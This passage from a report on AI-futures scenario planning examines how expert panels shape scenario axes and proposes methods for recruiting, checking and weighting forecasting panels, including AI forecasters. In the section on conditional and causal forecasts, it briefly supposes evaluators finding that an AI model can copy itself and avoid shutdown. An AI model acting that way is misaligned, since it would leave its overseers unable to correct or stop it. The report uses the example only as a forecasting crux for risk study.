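| Government Office for Science, 2026 set | Officials from 13 government bodies, and outside experts, 16 of them named | The office, after peer review | Capability; distribution and access; security; adoption; labour displacement; global cooperation |
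| Centre for Future Generations | 20 experts, none directly affiliated with industry | The centre's staff | Nine, including automated AI research, alignment, powerful open models and US–China rivalry |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Nine technical experts in interviews, and an OECD expert group as reviewers | The OECD team, within a topic agreed with the expert group | Pace of AI progress |
| World Economic Forum | Corporate chief strategy officers and other experts | The introduction presents the axes without explaining who chose them | AI advancement; workforce readiness |

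The OECD uses a single axis, on which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The World Economic Forum uses a standard two-by-two grid, in which AI advances either incrementally or exponentially, and the skills workers need for an AI-driven economy are either widespread or limited.

Each of these organisations discloses at least part of its panel, but some disclose more than others. The British office names 29 outside experts for its 2023 set, including six from Google DeepMind and one professor of economics. It lists government participants only by department, and its account of the method doesn't record who took part in the final vote or how the votes were split. The Centre for Future Generations gives a total of 20 experts but names 18. The OECD paper's annex on interviews names all nine interviewees but not the members of the expert group who reviewed the scenarios. The World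 Economic Forum identifies the communities it consulted and includes a list of contributors.

To see who influenced the axes, readers would need to know who proposed each one, who rated it and what the organisers did with the ratings, which even a complete list of names wouldn't show.

### Does the panel explain the axes?

Job losses seem to offer good evidence that the choice of experts shapes the axes. In 2023, the British office treated AI's effect on jobs as part of how much people use AI. In 2026, it made job losses a separate axis after feedback from peer reviewers, and the named outside experts include the economists Diane Coyle and Anton Korinek. The Centre for Future Generations consulted mainly people from AI policy and forecasting organisations, and job losses are not among its nine axes.

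But the British office doesn't say which reviewers asked for the change. Korinek had also advised on the 2023 set, so having an economist involved wasn't enough to produce a separate axis then. The earlier project also had other priorities. The Government Office for Science says that its experts contributed between April and September 2023, often to unreasonable deadlines, and that the work fed into that November's AI Safety Summit. By 2026, AI systems were more capable and used by many more people, which could have made jobs a more obvious axis to any panel.

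Jobs were not one of the axes, but one of the five scenarios from 2023 was still called "AI Disrupts the Workforce". Planners can write about job losses without an axis for them, but having one ensures that they consider both high and low losses.

Staff at the Centre for Future Generations began with 25 possible scenario parameters and kept nine that they considered reasonably independent of one another. They dropped job losses as "downstream", reasoning that these depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes, which their parameter for automated AI research partly captures. The dedicated expert group had not ranked the 25 parameters, but it later commented on scenario drafts built from the nine and could object to them.

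The staff's reasoning makes sense if the aim is to avoid two axes that move together. But the economists in the earlier study disagreed widely about the economic effects of equally capable AI, which suggests that job losses would vary a good deal even at a fixed level of capability. Experts could therefore disagree about whether job losses count as downstream.

Staff judgments mattered again when the centre narrowed down the combinations. It treated each parameter as a yes-or-no question, which gave 512 combinations. It then ruled out a US–China AI race or failed alignment in any future without automated AI research, in the case of alignment because weaker systems would make it less critical. Applied strictly, these two rules remove 192 of the 256 combinations without automated research and none of the others, so the share without it falls from half to a fifth.

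The staff later grouped the remaining combinations by judgment, so this fifth isn't the share of the final scenarios. Still, another panel might have kept the race, since governments also compete over technologies that cannot improve themselves. The centre also left out futures with powerful open models but no large-scale misuse. It considered them plausible but less relevant to policy.

The experts did change the scenarios at a later stage. The centre had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict, but the experts suggested that it could also lead to a long, tense rivalry, so the centre wrote an ending for each. This is better evidence of expert influence than a comparison of panels and axes, because the centre describes its plan before the feedback and what it changed afterwards.

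The brief explains the OECD exercise's single axis better than the choice of experts does. An OECD (2025) summary of a March 2025 meeting describes a plan to first study how AI might develop, then use the results to discuss its effects on particular sectors and topics. Capability scenarios were already one of the planned projects. Hobbs and colleagues chose nine interviewees for their knowledge of computer science or robotics, and all eight published interview questions concerned AI capabilities. Adding nine economists would probably not have produced a jobs axis if they had kept to these questions.

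The interviewees may still have influenced the details. They expected robotics to advance more slowly than many digital abilities and saw memory and learning as major weaknesses. Robotics lags behind in the scenario variant called "Digital-Only AI", as do memory and learning in "Forgetful AI". A different technical panel might have suggested other weaknesses, but the pace of progress would presumably have remained the main axis.

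Two World Economic Forum papers in the same series come closest to holding the panel constant while changing the subject. *Four Futures for the New Economy* (2025), published a month before the paper on jobs, used geopolitical stability and technology adoption as its axes. The World Economic Forum says this paper also drew on chief strategy officers and other experts. The individual participants may have differed, but the axes seem more likely to have changed because the subject moved from geoeconomics to jobs than because strategy officers changed their beliefs.

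When Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 British scenarios for its own planning, it removed the AI capability axis by assuming that capability would be high. It did this without convening a new panel to rank the axes. It reasoned that the health system needed to decide how to deploy, govern and benefit from advanced AI whether or not progress was rapid. Labour displacement is also missing from the uncertainties it reinterpreted for health and care, although it examined effects on the workforce in every scenario.

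The purpose of a scenario set also affects which ends of the axes appear in it. The British office wanted its 2023 set to test policies under difficult conditions, so it excluded largely favourable futures. None of the five scenarios scores above 3 out of 5 for global cooperation, although the axis extends to high cooperation. For the 2026 set, the office added a scenario called "Augmented Growth" to give a better balance of risks and opportunities.

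The panels also overlap. Hobbs and Docherty, who worked on the OECD scenarios, also advised the Centre for Future Generations. Docherty contributed to the 2023 British exercise and Hobbs to the 2026 one. Nick Jennings, a computer scientist, advised on the 2023 British exercise and was one of the OECD's nine interviewees. Some of the same people thus contributed to frameworks with one, five, six and nine axes, so the exercises are not independent samples of expert opinion.

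Comparing these exercises can show that axes vary with the panel, but it cannot show that the panel caused the difference, because the sponsor, brief, date and facilitators changed too. To isolate the panel's effect, the same facilitators would have to give the same brief to differently composed panels at about the same time, then apply the same rules for grouping and choosing the axes.

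## Choosing and checking a panel

Few planners can afford to repeat a whole exercise with several panels. With one panel, they can still choose its members deliberately and test how much the results depend on individual members. Most ways of doing this cost much less than recruiting a second panel, but none works in every case.

### Recruiting by belief

Profession is a weak guide to what people believe about AI, so organisers should also recruit by belief. They can group candidates by their answers to two or three screening questions and keep looking until no group is empty. McCaslin and colleagues partly planned for this by defining four groups, which combined high or low extinction risk (divided at 10 per cent) with short or long timelines (divided at 30 years until transformative AI). But 13 of their 21 experts put the risk above 10 per cent, and the team never asked directly about timelines.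 The interviews suggested that the more worried experts also expected AI sooner, so most of the sample probably belonged to the group with high risk and short timelines. If the team had asked for both forecasts before each interview, it could have noticed and corrected the imbalance.

Dividing lines should be chosen so that experts fall on both sides. LEAP's median expert in spring 2026 expected AGI around 2050, so a 30-year line would now put most experts on the same side. The belief should also divide people on the study's ultimate question. For the employment ministry, that belief is probably about how very capable AI would affect economic growth. Only about a fifth of the economists in the study by Karger and colleagues expected growth of 5 per cent or more under rapid AI progress, so a random draw of six economists would have roughly a one in four chance of including nobody with that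 view.

Four professions and four belief cells make 16 combinations, so three people in each would mean a panel of 48. Organisers can use a smaller panel if they only require enough people in each profession and each belief cell, rather than in every combination. People who think AI won't matter much will usually be the hardest to recruit, so organisers may have to pay them more or ask less of them. Even with every cell full, people who gave the same answers to the screening questions can have different cruxes.

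### Separating proposers from raters

Someone who has just spent an hour explaining why an event matters will probably rate it generously, and McCaslin's interviewees also stood to win $1,000. New raters have no such attachment, but they require a second round of recruitment and may misread a question because they didn't hear the interview it came from. Staff can also misunderstand the interviewee when they write up a question, so the team's procedure allowed them to send the finished questions back to the interviewee for comment.

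New raters may also reject any question that doesn't suit their own way of thinking. To guard against this, McCaslin and colleagues reserved places on the shortlist for questions that either camp valued, questions that both valued, and questions that seemed likely to reduce disagreement. They also reserved places for random picks from the low-ranked questions and for popular questions from forecasting platforms.

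The random picks test whether the filter works, but the study had only two. If one in five of the rejected questions were valuable, two picks would have a 36 per cent chance of including at least one, and ten picks would have an 89 per cent chance. At 20 minutes a question, the extra eight would take each rater nearly three hours.

### When to stop interviewing

Organisers can stop interviewing a group when its members rarely mention anything new. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a simple estimate for problems like this. The chance that the next crux someone mentions will be new is roughly:

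cruxes mentioned exactly once ÷ all mentions so far

Suppose 24 people mention three cruxes each, for 72 mentions in total, and 18 of the cruxes come up only once. About a quarter (18/72) of further mentions would then be of new cruxes, so another interview would add 0.75 of a new crux on average, which is probably worth an hour of someone's time. If only three cruxes had come up once, the organisers would need about eight more interviews to find one new crux.

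Most of the work comes after the interview. McCaslin's team wrote about three questions per interview and now expects that one or two would usually be more efficient. The estimate also depends on how staff group the answers. If they count two wordings of the same worry as separate cruxes, they will keep interviewing for too long, and if they merge different worries into one crux, they will stop too early.

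A low figure means only that the organisers have found nearly all the cruxes that the kinds of people they are recruiting would raise. Machine learning researchers might have no new cruxes to add when the first labour economist would add three, so organisers should calculate the figure separately for each group. Recruiting by referral also makes the figure fall too soon, because friends tend to mention the same cruxes.

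### Leaving out one group, then one person

A report should show each group's ranking next to the combined one. This takes little extra work, but publishing the ranking of a group of only two or three people may reveal who said what.

The organisers should then recalculate the combined ranking with each group left out, and again with each person left out. For a panel of twenty drawn from two groups, that makes 22 new rankings, which a spreadsheet can produce in seconds. In the earlier imaginary panel of sixteen superforecasters and four concerned experts, "no aligned AGI" led administrative disempowerment by 3.24 per cent of maximum VOI to 3.09. If each member gives their group's average scores, "no aligned AGI" stays first when any one superforecaster is left out, but leaving out any one expert puts administrative disempowerment ahead by 3.19 to 2.63. Resampling would also show that the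 lead is fragile, but leaving people out one at a time shows whose answers it depends on.

If the top crux depends on one person, the organisers should keep that person, ask why the crux matters so much to them, and look for others who might think the same way. If the crux still depends on one person after that, the organisers can include it in the report with a note.

Leaving out one expert at a time can miss a ranking that depends on two people with the same unusual opinion. Suppose a second superforecaster had matched the 25 per cent score that put administrative disempowerment first in the conditional trees study, while the other six averaged about 0.5. The mean would have been 6.6, and leaving out either of the two would still have left it at 4.0, well ahead of every other question for 2030, so the ranking would have looked stable. Leaving out each possible pair in turn would catch this,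 and a panel of twenty has only 190 pairs.

### Whether more accurate groups should count for more

The 2022 tournament gives planners little basis for weighting groups by how well they forecast. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations on the 38 questions with known outcomes, and the differences were not statistically significant.

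The groups differed on particular subjects. Across three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, domain experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters gave them 9.7 per cent. The gold-medal performance of AI systems at the 2025 Olympiad surprised both groups, since the experts had given it a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. On green technology, however, the experts did worse. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts had expected more technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Weights based on accuracy in one subject could therefore make the results worse in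 another.

Weighting experts by accuracy would not settle the argument about catastrophe either, because the institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their forecasts of long-run risk.

Heavy weighting also reduces a panel's effective size, which is the number of equally weighted people whose average would be just as stable. It equals the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. If five members of a panel of twenty each count ten times as much as each of the others, the effective size is about eight.

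Even a group that is more accurate may not be better at naming cruxes. On the tournament's resolved questions, the typical participant failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. The rule did well because most of the dramatic events didn't happen and the slow trends continued. But it could never produce a crux, because it includes nothing about what would cause change. Forecasters in tournaments also answer questions they are given, so their scores don't show whether they would have thought of good ones.

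The value of a crux depends on what a person would believe after either answer, but the question resolves only one way, so that value can be tested only in part. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that, as their questions resolve from 2030, they could check whether people change their forecasts as much as they had said they would. This would usefully measure how well people predict their own reactions, but even someone who predicts theirs perfectly can be reacting to the wrong thing.

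Researchers sometimes score panelists on how well they predict the rest of the panel's answers, because those answers are available immediately. These scores are a poor basis for weighting panelists' views. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computers that might have experiences, participants' accuracy at predicting each other's answers was largely unrelated to their own views on the subject, and may have come from guessing who else was in the sample. If so, weighting views by this accuracy would give insiders more influence because they know the other insiders.

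### Errors that every profession shares

LEAP's second survey, in August and September 2025, asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven famous mathematics problems, only one of which had been solved at the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median probability as 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040, with similar answers from every profession, the superforecasters and the public.

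A year later, OpenAI put about 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that within 88 hours the agents had proved that the equations sometimes break down. Quanta Magazine adds that the proof has passed a formal check in the programming language Lean.

The forecasts were a little less wrong than they look. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland points out that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. He therefore gave 2 per cent for 2027 but 40 per cent for 2030. The 2027 question should resolve as "no" even though the proof exists. Someone who foresaw the proof but overlooked the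 rule will then score worse on that question than someone who thought AI had no chance, which is another reason not to treat accuracy scores as a measure of insight.

Fine print doesn't explain everything, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best model to score 33 per cent on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. That meant solving only five of the 15 problems, but GPT-5.2 did it soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

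Mixing professions can't correct an error like this. Suppose every group's forecast is too low by the same 20 points, and each group also has an error of its own with a standard deviation of 4 points. The typical error, measured as the square root of the average squared error, is then:

√(20² + 4² ÷ number of groups)

That comes to 20.4 points with one profession and 20.1 with four. Recruiting the other three removes most of the errors specific to one group but does not reduce the shared error of 20 points.

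Recruiting experts with a mix of beliefs has a better chance of working. A quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least a 50 per cent chance that AI would help solve a Millennium problem by 2030, and a quarter of its superforecasters expected a score of at least 60 per cent on the programming problems by then. These views don't show in the medians, but organisers recruiting by belief would have looked for people who held them. The volunteers in the AI Futures Project's survey mostly expected human-level AI fairly soon. Their median forecast for the best 2025 score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and Epoch AI puts the result at 40.7 per cent. However, they were forecasting only a year ahead, which is easier, and they still underestimated a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 points.

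Organisers can check old cruxes by returning to forecasts that events have overtaken. Several LEAP participants who doubted that AI would solve a Millennium problem pointed out that models could solve fewer than 10 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on that tier. Organisers could now ask those participants how much their views have changed. If their views have hardly changed, the benchmark was not a crux for them.

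### AI forecasters as raters

AI systems could also join a panel as raters. On ForecastBench, which uses standard forecasting questions, several systems are statistically level with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* notes that the comparison extrapolates from forecasts the superforecasters made in 2024. In a more direct contest in summer 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that this gap was well within what chance could produce.

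AI systems are attractive as raters because they don't tire. Rating all 75 conditional trees questions at 20 minutes each would take a person 25 hours. An AI system could rate every question at length, and human raters could then review the ones it scored highly before organisers dropped any of them.

But rating a crux requires a conditional forecast, and AI systems are less reliable at those. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found that the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The specialists Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters at conditional forecasting and would improve gradually. They are preparing a benchmark to measure this ability.

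Planners also have to decide whether they want a conditional forecast or a causal one. If evaluators find that a model can copy itself and avoid shutdown, AI has probably advanced quickly, so the finding would be associated with higher risk even if the publicity made everyone more careful. The finding is a good crux as a warning sign, but a minister deciding whether to pay for more evaluators needs the causal forecast. One approach Alexander describes is to combine conditional forecasts over many background variables. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, compared with the 16 that McCaslin's superforecasters worked through. The institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv* to test whether AI systems can do this, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

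The Forecasting Research Institute already publishes AI-generated forecasts of catastrophe on a dashboard, the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), which it presents as a supplement to human judgment. Four models search the web and submit probabilities with short reasons, and the dashboard shows their median. In September 2026 the models gave a 6 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 12.3 per cent by 2100, compared with 2 and 5 per cent from LEAP's experts on a similar question.

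AIRO also includes something close to a crux. Each model forecasts how capable the best AI will be in six months, on an index that combines many benchmarks, and then forecasts the risks again assuming a higher or lower score. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that assuming a score at the top quarter of a model's expectations multiplied its forecast of catastrophe by 2030 by a median factor of 1.42, from 0.47 per cent. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely, one that raises the forecast by this factor and one that lowers it enough to keep the average at 0.47 per cent. By the earlier formulas, learning which had happened would be worth about 1.4 per cent of the maximum VOI. This is about the same as the superforecasters' figure for the pathogen question, although the dates and the ultimate question are different.

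So far, AI raters seem to add little to the range of views. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ran from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent, while the medians in the 2022 tournament were 0.73 per cent for superforecasters and 5 per cent for AI experts. The models' median was three times LEAP's, so they weren't simply repeating it, but all four came from OpenAI or Anthropic and had probably drawn on much of the same material. If the errors of k raters have an average correlation of r, the raters are equivalent to about k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, four models count as about 1.2 independent raters, and so do ten.

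AI forecasters may also copy market prices. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with prediction market prices. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, and GPT-4.5 is an old model. Still, a rater that repeats the market price adds nothing to a panel that can look the price up. Adding weaker systems doesn't help either. In the contest that Wilson describes, a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals. AI forecasters also seem to share the human error about AI itself. According to Alexander, the top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

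To find out whether an AI system widens their own list, organisers can ask it for cruxes before it sees anyone else's, then count the suggestions that no human had made and that human raters score highly. They should report its ratings separately and leave them out of the combined average. Asking it to answer as an economist would make it a stand-in, and McCaslin's human stand-ins did badly even though they knew the experts.

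### When a narrow panel is better

A narrow panel works better than a broad one when planners already know which mechanism they want to understand. Suppose a health ministry wants to know what would allow a small group to make a dangerous pathogen with AI's help. Biosecurity specialists are much more likely than AI experts to hold the relevant cruxes, so a dozen interviews with them will probably find more than a dozen spread across several fields. They also need no briefing, and they can tell when a colleague has skipped a difficult step. Testing a method is another good reason to recruit narrowly. McCaslin and colleagues defend their unrepresentative sample by saying they wanted to see whether the interviews produced better questions.

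The ministry chose its specialists for their interest in pathogens, so they can't tell it whether pathogens matter more than unemployment or cyberattacks. It should let a broader panel choose the scenario axes and use the specialists' cruxes to fill in the detail. The specialists should still differ in their opinions, and they should include, for example, a laboratory scientist who thinks AI's written instructions would be nearly useless in the lab.

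### What to disclose

Readers can correct some mistakes if they have enough information. LEAP's first report stated that the average expert gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23 per cent chance. Readers commenting on *Introducing LEAP* objected that the survey had instead asked what share of LEAP's panelists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the best match. The institute changed the wording.

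A report that ranks cruxes should disclose:

- where the organisers found their candidates, and how many they invited, accepted and lost by each route
- the size of each group, its members' forecasts on the ultimate question before the study began, and any financial stake they have in the answer
- who proposed each crux and who rated it, and which ones the staff merged, reworded or dropped
- the exact wording of every question
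- each group's own ranking, the method of averaging, and whether the top cruxes change when the organisers leave out one group or one person
- which AI systems took part, on what date, with what instructions, and whether they had seen the human answers
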